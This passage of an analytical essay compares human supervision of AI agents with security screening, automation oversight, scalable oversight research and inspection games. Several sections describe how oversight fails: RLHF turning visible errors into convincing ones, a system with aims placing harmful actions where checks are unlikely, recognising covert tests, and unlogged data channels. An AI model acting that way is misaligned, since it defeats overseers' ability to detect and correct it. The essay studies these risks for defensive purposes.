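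A much larger dataset, of about 200 million trials, comes from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search simulated X-rays of luggage for 78 kinds of forbidden item. Thirty of these appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found only 27% of those, compared with 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. The researchers, Adam Biggs and Stephen Mitroff, had argued six years earlier that people seldom miss rare targets if they can correct themselves.

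Mitroff and Biggs (2013), in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, found that detection closely followed the logarithm of an item's frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered detection by about the same number of percentage points. The players were playing for fun and missing dynamite harmed no one, so the 27% detection rate is weak evidence about professionals. That rate also combines the effects of rarity and unfamiliarity, because a player who has seen an item only once or twice may not know what it looks like. For that player, seeing more examples would amount to training.

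An airport that plants images of pistols can therefore expect its screeners to get better at finding pistols, but has little reason to expect them to get better at finding a type of bomb it never includes. Even for familiar targets, planted images may not be the best use of people's time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test images did not improve sensitivity over having each scan screened twice.

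### Bainbridge's ironies

Unlike a guard at an X-ray machine, who does the searching, a supervisor of automation watches a system do the work. In *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 article about process plants and flight decks, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why such supervision is hard.

Her argument starts with a designer who thinks operators are slow and unreliable, and so automates as much of the work as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, this means checking that the system works properly and taking over when it doesn't.

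Taking over requires skill, and people lose skills they don't use. Someone who ran a plant by hand for ten years and has watched a screen for the five years since may handle it clumsily in an emergency. They also need to know what state the plant is in. Bainbridge noted that operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before they took over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. In an emergency, they don't have that time. She thought the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never develop those skills.

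Bainbridge drew on vigilance research to argue that even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. The designer can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators write down readings doesn't guarantee attention either, since people can copy numbers without taking them in.

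Even an operator with perfect attention might not be able to judge the computer's decisions. The company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and now asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, or decides faster, the operator can't follow its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

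Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because they give operators the least practice. She suggested regular time at the manual controls or in a simulator. But she admitted that simulators cannot reproduce unforeseen faults.

Her article makes an argument without reporting an experiment, and some of its steps are stronger than others. The step about judging decisions depends heavily on the task, because checking work can be much easier than doing it. A manager who can't code can still see that payroll software has paid someone twice. Others have since tested predictions from the steps about attention and skill.

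### Complacency and lost skill

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested attention in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Volunteers used a simple flight simulation on a PC, steering and managing the fuel by hand while an automatic routine dealt with faults in the aircraft's systems. The routine missed some faults, which the volunteers were supposed to catch. For some volunteers the routine was equally reliable throughout, and for others it switched between high and low reliability every ten minutes.

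The volunteers with the steady routine caught only about 33% of the faults the routine missed, while those with the changeable routine caught about 82%. In a second experiment, the volunteers had no steering or fuel to manage, and they caught the missed faults very efficiently with either routine.

People can watch a machine well, at least for the length of an experiment, if they have nothing else to do. They do worse when they have other work and the machine gives them no reason to worry. This is a problem for supervising AI agents, because much of their appeal is that people can do other things while supervising them.

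Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000, in *Attention and Complacency*, that the word "complacency" assumes the operator has done something wrong. A person with several things to watch ought to look least often at the one that seldom fails, and even the best possible schedule will miss some failures. If they are right, telling operators to be less complacent is unfair and probably useless. The missed faults are still just as dangerous, so a better remedy may be to give the operator fewer things to watch.

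Another remedy is rotation, in which people alternate between supervising a task and doing it. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy reported in 1996 that people caught more of the automation's failures after doing its task by hand for ten minutes. This is some of the better evidence for rotation, but it shows only that attention improves within a session, not that rotation preserves skill over the years.

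Some evidence on how using AI affects skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Four centres in Poland introduced an AI system that points out possible growths on the screen, and afterwards used it in some examinations but not in others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked only at examinations done without the system. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these patients (226 of 795) in the three months before the system was introduced and in 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

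The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience is not the explanation. But the later examinations were not randomly assigned to AI or no AI, and the patients examined without it may have differed from the earlier ones. The doctors' workload may also have changed. Three months seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. They might instead have got used to waiting for the AI to point something out, a habit they could perhaps drop as quickly as they picked it up. Either the habit or a loss of skill would have the same effect on a patient examined without the AI.

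### Supervising AI agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh work at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Samir Passi works at the research institute Data & Society. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising agents causes people to lose the abilities they need to supervise them.

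Part of their case is about workload. The user of an agent wants the job done but also has to judge whether each step is safe, which means keeping track of the agent's plan, past actions and current state. People cope by taking shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time but fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests are poor.

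People who hand their work to an agent also get less practice at it, and beginners may never learn it. The evidence that this makes them worse supervisors is limited, because much of it concerns people who use AI to do a task, not people who supervise it. One study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that is little evidence that a supervisor would miss a dangerous command. The argument fits best where the supervisor used to do the agent's work, as many programmers did. It can't be true of every supervisor, since a guard who searches bags all day is practising the skill the job requires.

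Mitchell and colleagues also describe how tired supervisors could make agents worse. A tired person may approve a plan because it reads well. If a developer counts approvals as successes in training, the model will learn to write plans that read well and are easy to skim, which makes the next tired person more likely to approve. They present this loop as a possibility and don't claim to have observed it. Developers could look for it by checking whether an agent's summaries become shorter or more confident as its users tire.

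Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between work with and without AI, and regular practice at the underlying task. They also recommend having supervisors write down their own view before they see the agent's, and planting known errors in the agent's output. If a supervisor misses a planted error, the employer could order a break, a change of task or retraining. They admit that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data for other purposes, such as judging performance. They collected these ideas from earlier research and added a few of their own, but did not test how well any of them works with agents.

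They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise, often while the next steps are already under way. This is a good reason to expect a harder adjustment, but it doesn't show that people won't manage it. They also argue that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up, which would be a problem even for people who adapt well.

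### Green's case against relying on oversight rules

Lawmakers mostly respond to faulty automated decisions by requiring a person to oversee them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people can't provide the required oversight. He also argued that the policies legitimise flawed systems by making it look as though someone has dealt with the risk.

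In a hypothetical case, a city wants to buy software that scores families for the risk of child neglect. Critics show that the scores are often wrong, but officials answer that a caseworker will make every final decision, and the city buys the software. If the caseworkers mostly follow the scores, the families are no better protected than before, but the purchase was easier to defend. When a decision goes wrong, the vendor can point out that a caseworker approved it, even though the caseworker may have had little more real influence than the operators in Douer and Meyer's model.

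Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight is effective. The public could then review and reject the proposal. This is much stricter than the EU AI Act's requirement that systems allow people to remain aware of automation bias, and the experiments on complacency give little reason to think awareness is enough.

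His claim about people's limits has better support than his claim about legitimacy. Showing that oversight rules lead agencies to adopt bad systems requires knowing what those agencies would have done without the rules. Some would have bought the software anyway, and the families it scores are better off with a caseworker who catches a third of the errors than with no one checking.

The demand for evidence is justified even if Green is wrong about that. Before relying on the software, the city could covertly plant faulty scores and see how many its caseworkers caught. If they caught only half, the city would have to improve the scores or do without them, because it could no longer count on the caseworkers to correct the software's errors.

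## The case that a capable AI system is unlike a fixed post

A city can plant faulty scores among its caseworkers' files only if somebody knows which scores are faulty. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, worry about work that nobody involved can check for errors. In their view, supervision weakens as the system becomes more capable, even when the supervisors are rested, trained and paying attention. If they are right, measures that would improve a guard post will help less as AI agents become more capable.

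### From too little time to too little understanding

Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) explains it with the example of a robot that cleans an office. The owner wants an office that would look clean after a few hours of close inspection. Nobody can spend hours checking every attempt the robot makes in training, so developers reward something quicker to check, such as the absence of visible dirt. A robot that learns from the quick check may hide the mess under a rug. Amodei and colleagues suggested combining many quick checks with a few thorough ones, so that the robot could learn when the quick ones are reliable.

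The owner in this example understands cleaning well and lacks only time. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper, wrote essays in the same period about a harder case, in which the system knows more than its overseer. He imagined an agent that always takes the action its overseer would rate highest after long thought. Such an agent does only what looks good to both of them, so a weak overseer limits how useful it can be. The overseer may also rate an action highly because they have misunderstood it, and an agent that searches for high ratings may find such actions.

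Christiano later gave the example of an AI that designs a particle accelerator and defends the design with physics nobody can follow. The people in charge can build it and see what happens, or they can refuse and give up much of what the AI could do for them. He proposed giving the overseer help from AI systems, so that the overseer and the agent improve together.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may be better than us at most of the skills a task needs. No AI system was broadly better than people at the time, so the paper proposed experiments on tasks that specialists can do but ordinary people and AI models cannot. Ordinary people play the outmatched supervisor, and specialists supply the right answers. The design is sensible, but it doesn't cover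 the accelerator case, where there are no specialists to ask.

*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that this emphasis on what people can't understand is misplaced. People could understand most of an AI's actions if they spent long enough on each, but the time would cost too much. If an AI is only slightly smarter than people, a developer that spent its whole budget checking one dangerous action would probably see what was wrong. But the developer has many actions to check, and at an hour each, the 10,000 actions in the earlier example would take one person about five years.

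*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research (2026)* sets the 2016 and 2022 definitions side by side. Its authors say they know of no research on how people could oversee large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments of automated AI research. This gap is surprising because the original problem was a shortage of human time.

### How an agent differs from a visitor with a bag

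Some differences between a guard's job and a programmer's are differences of degree, meaning they would shrink if the employer paid for more supervision of the same kind. A difference in kind would remain however many supervisors the employer hired.

A guard watches one entrance, while an agent may read email, change files and send data over a network within the same minute. This is a difference of degree, since a company can cut off some of the agent's access or assign people to watch each part of it, much as a building manager can lock a side door or put a guard there. Speed is mostly a matter of degree too, because a company can make the agent wait for approval and accept slower work.

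Waiting only helps a supervisor who knows what to look for. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue that real-time oversight of code written by language models is not meaningful in complex systems, because even developers often don't understand what a change will do. They acknowledge that developers can test such code, or sometimes prove that it meets a specification.

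The guard also has a list of prohibited items. *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates* notes that a tool has a fixed set of uses, such as the buttons in a program, whereas people can ask a general AI system for almost anything in ordinary language. The things that can go wrong are as varied as the requests. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes what happened when Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold novelty metal cubes at a loss and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. It also offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, which nobody would have thought to list alongside theft and short change as something a shopkeeper might do wrong.

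A company can instead list what the agent may do and block everything else. This works well for a machine with a narrow job. Manheim and Homewood's example is a fuel injection pump, which engineers control with limits set in advance because it runs too fast for anyone to watch. But they think such limits can't be designed for a system whose surroundings change or whose scope of action is open. A company could narrow the agent's job until a list covers it, but it would lose much of what made the agent worth having.

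Gardhouse and colleagues find the same difficulty in the EU AI Act, which tacitly assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use and that its risks stay fairly stable afterward. They add that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones. The oversight duties in Article 14 may therefore not apply to many of them.

The clearest difference in kind is that the supervisor of a capable AI system may be unable to recognise a threat. A guard who misses a pistol could have recognised it, and a colleague who checks again may well spot it. If each reviewer independently misses 20% of threats, two will both miss 4%, and three will all miss 0.8%. But if a command is harmful for a reason that none of the three understands, all three will approve it. Manheim and Homewood argue that, in human review generally, further review helps when people are fallible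 but not when they lack the understanding to find that type of failure.

It is less clear how often this happens. Checking work is often easier than doing it, and reviewers who lack the necessary knowledge could often acquire it in a month, so the problem would again be one of resources. The difference in kind applies fully only to work that no available person could judge in a practical amount of time. That would include Christiano's accelerator, but probably not most of the code that agents write today.

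A guard's evidence comes from an X-ray machine that belongs to the building. A visitor can hide a knife behind an umbrella, but the machine still produces the image. An AI agent often produces the evidence its supervisor sees, including the summary of its work, the comments that explain its code and the tests that are supposed to show that the code works. Having more people read the same summary won't reveal what it leaves out. A company can fix much of this by having ordinary software record every command in a log that the agent can't alter. The supervisor then has independent evidence of what the agent did, but may still have to rely on the agent's own explanation of why.

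Visitors to a building are mostly unconnected, while a company may run many copies of one model, which can all share a fault. Suppose that each of 1,000 visitors independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of carrying a gun. On average one gun arrives, and more than five almost never arrive. Now suppose that a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of having a fault that makes all 1,000 of its copies take the same harmful action. The average is still one harmful action, but the actual number is either zero or 1,000.

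This can make the supervisor's job easier. Someone who recognises the harmful action even half the time will almost certainly catch it within the first ten copies they check, and can then stop the rest. A guard who finds one gun, by contrast, learns very little about the next visitor's bag. But if the supervisor can't recognise the action, all thousand copies get through, and the next supervisor will probably let them through as well.

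### What training on approval selects for

An agent also differs from a visitor because people similar to its supervisor helped shape it. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 60 are correct, 30 are visibly wrong and 10 are wrong but convincing. Human judges approve the 70 that look right. The developer then trains the model to earn more approval, which turns half of the 30 visible errors into correct answers and the other half into convincing errors.

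| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 75 |
| Visibly wrong | 30 | 0 |
| Wrong but convincing | 10 | 25 |
| Approved | 70 | 100 |
| Share of errors that people catch | 75% | 0% |

The model now makes 25 errors instead of 40. The developer sees approval rise by 30 points, but accuracy has risen by only 15, and more than twice as many errors now get past the judges. The judges are as skilled and careful as before, yet their hit rate has dropped from 75% to zero because the only errors left are ones they can't detect. More training on their approval can't remove these errors, since the judges rate them as highly as correct answers.

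Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much loss undetected errors cause. Suppose a visible error causes one unit of loss, because somebody has to send it back, and an undetected one causes k units. The total loss is 30 + 10k before training and 25k afterwards, so training has made things worse if k is more than 2. If training had turned 90% of the visible errors into correct answers, it would have made things worse only if k were more than 10. A wrong restaurant recommendation may do little more harm when nobody notices it than when somebody does. A security hole in a bank's software could easily do a thousand times more harm if it goes unnoticed.

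Amodei and colleagues placed this kind of failure under Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In their example, a robot normally uses more bleach the more it cleans. If its owner rewards it for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain.

Smugglers also study checkpoints, so adaptation alone does not set AI apart. If customs officers open every suitcase with a false bottom, the smugglers who stay in business will be those who hide goods another way. Training also selects for whatever gets past the check, and the greater speed, far larger number of attempts and absence of any risk of arrest are differences of degree. But unlike a customs check, which doesn't turn honest travellers into smugglers, training on approval can turn an obvious mistake into a hidden one even though nobody was trying to hide anything.

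### An experiment with real evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with real people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual term for training on approval. They used two small models, now mainly of historical interest. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and the other wrote Python programs.

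For the questions, the reward came from a second model that predicted human judgments. One version of this second model learned from people who judged similar arguments without a time limit, and another from ChatbotArena, a site where users compare the outputs of two models. For the programs, the researchers observed that people checking code wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. They then rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the set.

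Afterwards, 35 people judged the answers and 10 students judged the programs, without knowing whether an output came from before or after the training. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and they earned more money for correct judgments.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs approved, before → after | Judgments in error, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, untimed judgments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
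| Questions, ChatbotArena | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. In the first row, people choosing between two answers ended up doing worse than chance.

The students put at least as much effort into checking programs from after the training, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. But those programs were harder to read, and the wrong ones could pass every test a student wrote. In one case, the program from after the training passed only 27% of the full set of tests but all of the student's own, while the one from before passed 58% of the full set but failed the student's first test.

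Wen and colleagues also rewarded models for true correctness instead of predicted approval. Those models became more accurate, and people missed their remaining errors far less often. This is good evidence that rewarding predicted approval caused the problem.

The study is weaker evidence that people can't supervise systems more capable than themselves. The evaluators had three minutes, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, perhaps 3,700 words, which takes roughly a quarter of an hour to read. The evaluators were therefore short of time, like the owner of the cleaning robot, whereas the people who supplied the correct answers had no time limit. The programming result also rests on only ten students, nine of whom did worse (p = 0.049), and the reward copied a weakness the researchers had already seen.

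### Measuring the gap

Two papers from 2025 describe more precisely when supervision fails in this way. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from the fact that people reward what they believe a system did. In a 2017 experiment, for example, evaluators watching video of a simulated robot hand sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball it was supposed to grasp.

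Lang and Forré treat behaviour as a set of features, each of which a person values to some degree:

true value = sum over features of (how far it is present × how much the person values it)

feedback = sum over features of (how far the person believes it is present × how much they value it)

If a grasp is worth 1, the robot hand earns feedback of 1 for hovering in front of the ball, which has a true value of 0. A developer who knew what the evaluator believed could credit the approval to grasping instead of hovering. Lang and Forré prove that, under certain conditions, this recovers what the person really values. They concede that nobody can yet list even the features a person uses, so the method remains a proposal.

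*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) treats supervision as a game between a weaker and a stronger player and gives each an Elo score, the rating used in chess. Under the usual Elo formula, a player 200 points behind wins about 24% of the time, and one 400 points behind about 9%. In this model, a player's score stays flat until the player can do the task at all, then rises with general ability until extra ability no longer helps.

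The upper plateau matters for the alignment researchers' claim because supervision need not weaken when a task is so simple that a more capable system gains nothing from its extra ability. Engels fitted such curves to four games, including a debate and a search for backdoors in code. The overseers were AI models, so the results are little evidence of where the plateaus lie for people.

### Error, selection and aims

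Most of the alignment researchers' case doesn't depend on an AI that wants to deceive its supervisors, though people often take it as a warning about one. Claude's offer to deliver products in a blazer was an ordinary mistake, and a supervisor can fail to understand a program even if the AI that wrote it was doing its best. Convincing errors can spread through training because people approve them, whether or not the model has any aim beyond producing the next answer. Guards, by contrast, have always dealt with people who want to get past them.

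Methods for catching deliberate deception may also miss errors that arise by selection. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small program that checks a model's internal activity for signs of bad behaviour. Earlier researchers had used a similar probe on a model they had purposely trained to write flawed code when its input contained a trigger. That probe scored 99.3% at distinguishing flawed programs from sound ones, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. On the model trained for approval, Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than guessing. That model may have had no hidden intention to find, or the probe may not have suited it.

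A system with aims of its own could also choose when to cause harm. In the earlier example, a supervisor who checked a random fifth of 10,000 actions caught an average of 1.6 of the 10 harmful ones. If the system could tell which actions the supervisor would check, it could put all 10 harmful ones among the others, and the supervisor would catch none. It might also recognise covert tests. Amodei and colleagues proposed planting weaknesses that a well-behaved system would not exploit, but warned that a capable enough system might recognise the trap and do less obvious harm elsewhere.

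Behaving well only in tests doesn't prove that an agent has a plan. If a developer penalises harmful actions only in tests that look different from real work, training may produce a model that behaves well only when its task looks like a test. AI agents exceeded their instructions in several incidents in 2026, but an agent can do that by mistake. Whether or not the agent has a plan, the supervisor's measured hit rate will be too high, and the practical remedy is to make the checks unpredictable and indistinguishable from ordinary work.

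## The case for random inspection and deterrence

A ticket inspector on a tram may check one passenger in twenty and miss nearly every fare-dodger, yet most people will buy a ticket if the fine is high enough. So far, supervision has counted as successful only when a supervisor catches a threat. Inspection theorists also count the violations that people decide not to risk. In their view, an inspectorate with few staff can miss most violations and still do its job, as long as the expected penalty for a violation is greater than the gain.

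### The inspection game

The theory began with arms control. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, asked how an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items should choose them. The items might be products from an assembly line, or tremors that could be secret nuclear tests. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, describe the same problem using a customs inspector and a smuggler.

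*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes Dresher's game, in which an inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods to cover. The smuggler makes at most one run and can count the inspector's visits. Suppose there are two periods and one inspection. For the smuggler, a successful run is worth 1, getting caught is worth −1, and staying at home is worth 0.

The inspector should come on the first night with probability 1/3 and otherwise on the second. A smuggler who waits can run safely on the second night if the inspector came on the first, and can otherwise stay at home. Under this plan, running on the first night and waiting are both worth 1/3 on average, and no other plan by the inspector holds the smuggler to less. If the inspector tossed a coin to choose the night, waiting would be worth 0.5. The inspector should favour the second night because an unused inspection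 keeps the smuggler at home.

Researchers have since used such games to study accounting, insurance and environmental monitoring, according to the survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002).

### When inspection deters

The simplest condition for deterrence needs no sequence of nights. A violator gains g if nobody detects the violation and loses L if somebody does, while complying is worth 0. Inspection occurs with probability p and detects the violation with probability d, which is the inspector's hit rate. The chance of detection is pd, so the violator can expect

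(1 − pd)g − pdL = g − pd(g + L).

Violating is no better than complying if this is zero or less, which means that

p ≥ g / [d(g + L)].

Suppose a violation gains 1 and detection costs 9.

| Hit rate when inspecting (d) | Share of cases to inspect (p) |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 12.5% |
| 0.50 | 20% |
| 0.20 | 50% |
| 0.10 | 100% |
| 0.05 | 200%, which is impossible |

With a hit rate of 0.5, inspecting 20% of cases is enough to deter violations, even though the inspectors would catch only one violation in ten. With a hit rate of 0.05, p, the share of cases inspected, would have to be 2, which is impossible. If the inspectors examined every case, a violation would still be worth 0.5 on average to the violator, so no amount of inspection deters it.

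Randomness can therefore make up for few inspectors, but not for inspectors who can't recognise the violation. In theory, a heavier penalty could compensate for poor recognition. If the inspectors examined everything at a hit rate of 0.05, a penalty of 19 would be enough. But no penalty helps if the hit rate is zero, as it would be for work that alignment researchers worry nobody can judge.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because people who may be punished even if they comply have less reason to do so. If inspectors are as likely to punish the innocent as the guilty, the penalty doesn't deter anyone.

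*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies an inspection game to audits of how companies handle data. In its example, an auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and recognises 80% of the deficient ones among those checked. The chance of detecting a given deficiency is then 32% in one year and about 69% over three. The book concludes that better detection or better-chosen checks would help more than extra auditors. Its example illustrates this poorly, because recognising every deficiency in the checked controls would raise the yearly chance only to 40%, while checking all 20 controls would raise it to 80%. The advice makes more sense where auditors miss many of the deficiencies in the controls they check, or where automated checks can cheaply help them recognise more.

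Catching a violator eventually may deter the next one, but it can be too late to prevent the harm. *Timely inspection and deterrence* deals with agreements that have a "critical time", the longest a violation can go undetected before the agreement fails in its purpose. For an agent that can delete a database, the critical time may be less than a second.

### Keeping up inspections that find nothing

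If inspections work, they find very little, and the inspectors may start to wonder why they bother. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, analyse this problem for a pair of AI models. One model, the solver, answers questions, and the other, the auditor, decides whether to have an answer checked. In their basic version, which assumes that checks are accurate, the two sides balance when

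share of good answers = (value of a catch − cost of an audit) / (value of a catch + cost of a false alarm)

share of answers audited = solver's gain from a bad answer / gap between reward and penalty.

Suppose the auditor gains 10 for catching a bad answer, loses 1 for each audit and loses nothing extra for a false alarm. Suppose the solver gains 1 from a bad answer, and the gap between its reward and its penalty is 10. The two models are then in balance when 90% of answers are good and the auditor checks 10%. If the developer doubles the gap to 20 with a harsher penalty, the auditor checks only 5% of answers, but the share of good answers stays at 90%. Agarwal and colleagues add that the models won't generally settle at this balance, and they propose changing the rewards during training.

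An inspector can avoid this problem by committing to a rate of inspection and keeping to it even when inspections find nothing. Theorists call this inspector leadership. The inspector announces the odds of an inspection but keeps the dates secret. In the published version of von Stengel's paper (2016), a smuggler who would sometimes break the law without this commitment obeys it for as long as any inspections remain.

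The same advice would suit a company that uses AI agents. A programmer who decides each morning whether to read the agent's log will probably stop reading it after a month without trouble. A rule that somebody reads a random 5% of the log, regardless of last month's results, is easier to keep to, and a manager can check that the reading gets done.

### Randomised checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

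Police at Los Angeles International Airport can't put a checkpoint on every road into it. They used to run one checkpoint a day in a fixed, repeating order (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010, *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*). An attacker who watched for long enough could have worked out which roads would be clear.

Suppose the police can check one of five roads each day. If they follow a fixed rotation, an attacker can choose a road where p, the probability of a check, is zero. If they choose the road at random, p is 0.2 on every road, with no need for more officers. With a gain of 1, a loss of 9 and a hit rate of 0.5, that probability is just enough to deter an attack.

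But some roads lead to better targets. If attackers would gain 3 instead of 1 by using one of the roads, the police need a checkpoint there 50% of the time. They still need one on each of the other four roads 20% of the time, for an average of 1.3 checkpoints a day. If they can staff only one, they have to decide where to accept more risk.

A program called ARMOR has helped police at Los Angeles International Airport schedule road checkpoints since August 2007 and dog patrols since that November. *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, explains how it works. Experts estimate what each side would gain or lose from an attack on each target, for several types of attacker. The program then calculates the best odds for the police to use, assuming attackers have studied them, and draws a random schedule from those odds. In one illustration, the police have two checkpoints for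 three roads, and the third road matters little. ARMOR might choose the first two roads 70% of the time and each of the other pairs 15% of the time. The first two roads would then each have a checkpoint on 85% of days, and the third on 30%.

In the model, three dog teams scheduled by ARMOR scored higher than six assigned to terminals with equal odds (1.37 against −1.47 on one Friday). With equal numbers of dogs, ARMOR could not have scored lower, because its schedule is by definition the best one for the payoffs used in the scoring. Its higher score with half the dogs is more impressive, but still depends on the experts' estimates and on attackers behaving as the model assumes.

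Taylor and colleagues therefore also report experiments in which people played the attacker in a game against pirates guarding their gold, and earned money for doing well. ARMOR's schedules did better than random schedules with equal odds, whether or not the players could observe the defences. Most of the players probably had little in common with terrorists, but they were trying to win.

The evidence from the airport itself is weaker. In January 2009, seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints turned up firearms and led to five arrests. Taylor and colleagues took this to mean that the checkpoints were catching potential attackers at a high rate. That rate is hard to judge because they give no count of the cars searched or the guns missed, and someone with two unloaded shotguns in the car may not be planning an attack. The police had also received money for more checkpoints, so a simple comparison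 with earlier years wouldn't isolate ARMOR's effect.

Nobody can count the attackers who stayed away, so the number of attacks ARMOR has deterred is unknown. Taylor and colleagues accept that deterrence is generally impossible to measure directly. They considered switching the system on and off on different days, but thought this impractical at best and unethical at worst. The case for a random schedule over a predictable one is still strong, because it rests on what an observant attacker could do.

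### Nuclear inspectors and undeclared sites

A random schedule works only if the inspector might go where the violation is. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks their nuclear material. Before 1991 it relied mainly on accounting, in which a state declared its material and where it was held, and inspectors visited those places to see whether any was missing.

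Iraq signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, but it also ran a secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Part of this work took place at Tuwaitha, a site where inspectors regularly visited other buildings. The inspectors found the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers. *Inspection games in arms control* lists the "perceived failures" of the treaty system in Iraq and North Korea among the problems that shaped later research.

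The inspectors may have been quite good at checking the material Iraq declared, but p was close to zero for the undeclared buildings. Visiting the declared buildings more often or counting their uranium more carefully would not have changed that. Dresher's 1962 study had already considered a violator who tampers with the set of items the inspector samples from.

The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, whose model text dates from 1997. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, research on making nuclear fuel, the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They can also wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material, which may reveal work the state has tried to hide.

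In the formula, the short-notice visits raise p for places that inspectors previously couldn't reach, and the swabs raise d. The protocol doesn't let inspectors search a whole country, so they still need some reason to look in a particular place. It is also voluntary, and a government with something to hide has good reason to refuse it.

A company that inspects a random sample of an AI agent's logged actions will miss any action the log doesn't record. If the agent can send data through an unrecorded connection, reading more of the log won't reveal the transfer. The company has to close the connection or start recording it.

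### Can an AI system be deterred?

Deterrence assumes a violator who weighs penalties, believes that inspections happen and can't tell when one is coming. A smuggler fits this description fairly well, but even among people it is hard to know how much good behaviour comes from inspection. *Inspector Leadership* observes that inspected parties obey the rules in the vast majority of cases, though some of them presumably would obey without any inspector.

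It is doubtful that AI models weigh penalties, and Agarwal and colleagues avoid assuming that they do. They use "incentive" to mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely. A penalty can therefore change the behaviour of a model that has never thought about penalties.

One experiment tested this idea with two copies of a small model. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer, and the auditor could write a test meant to expose a fault. The rewards for both changed during training. Wrong programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6% of the solver's outputs. They stayed near 60% in three comparison runs, two of which had an auditor and fixed rewards.

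Part of the improvement came from the solver declining more often. On a separate set of 400 problems, it gave fewer wrong programs than a solver trained with a simple fixed reward (57% against 84%), but it also solved fewer problems. Each kind of solver was trained only once. The experiment is reasonable evidence that penalties during training can change what a model does.

There is much weaker evidence that inspections would deter a model already in use. Developers usually don't update a released model's weights while it works, so catching it misbehaving won't change what it does later unless somebody retrains it or changes its instructions. A capable model might read about the inspections and take them into account, but it isn't clear what it would lose by being caught.

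Even in training, a penalty can't remove mistakes the model doesn't know how to avoid. Agarwal and colleagues account for this with an error rate, ε, which is the chance that an answer turns out the opposite of what the solver aimed for. The penalty's force is proportional to 1 − 2ε, so an error rate of 25% halves it.

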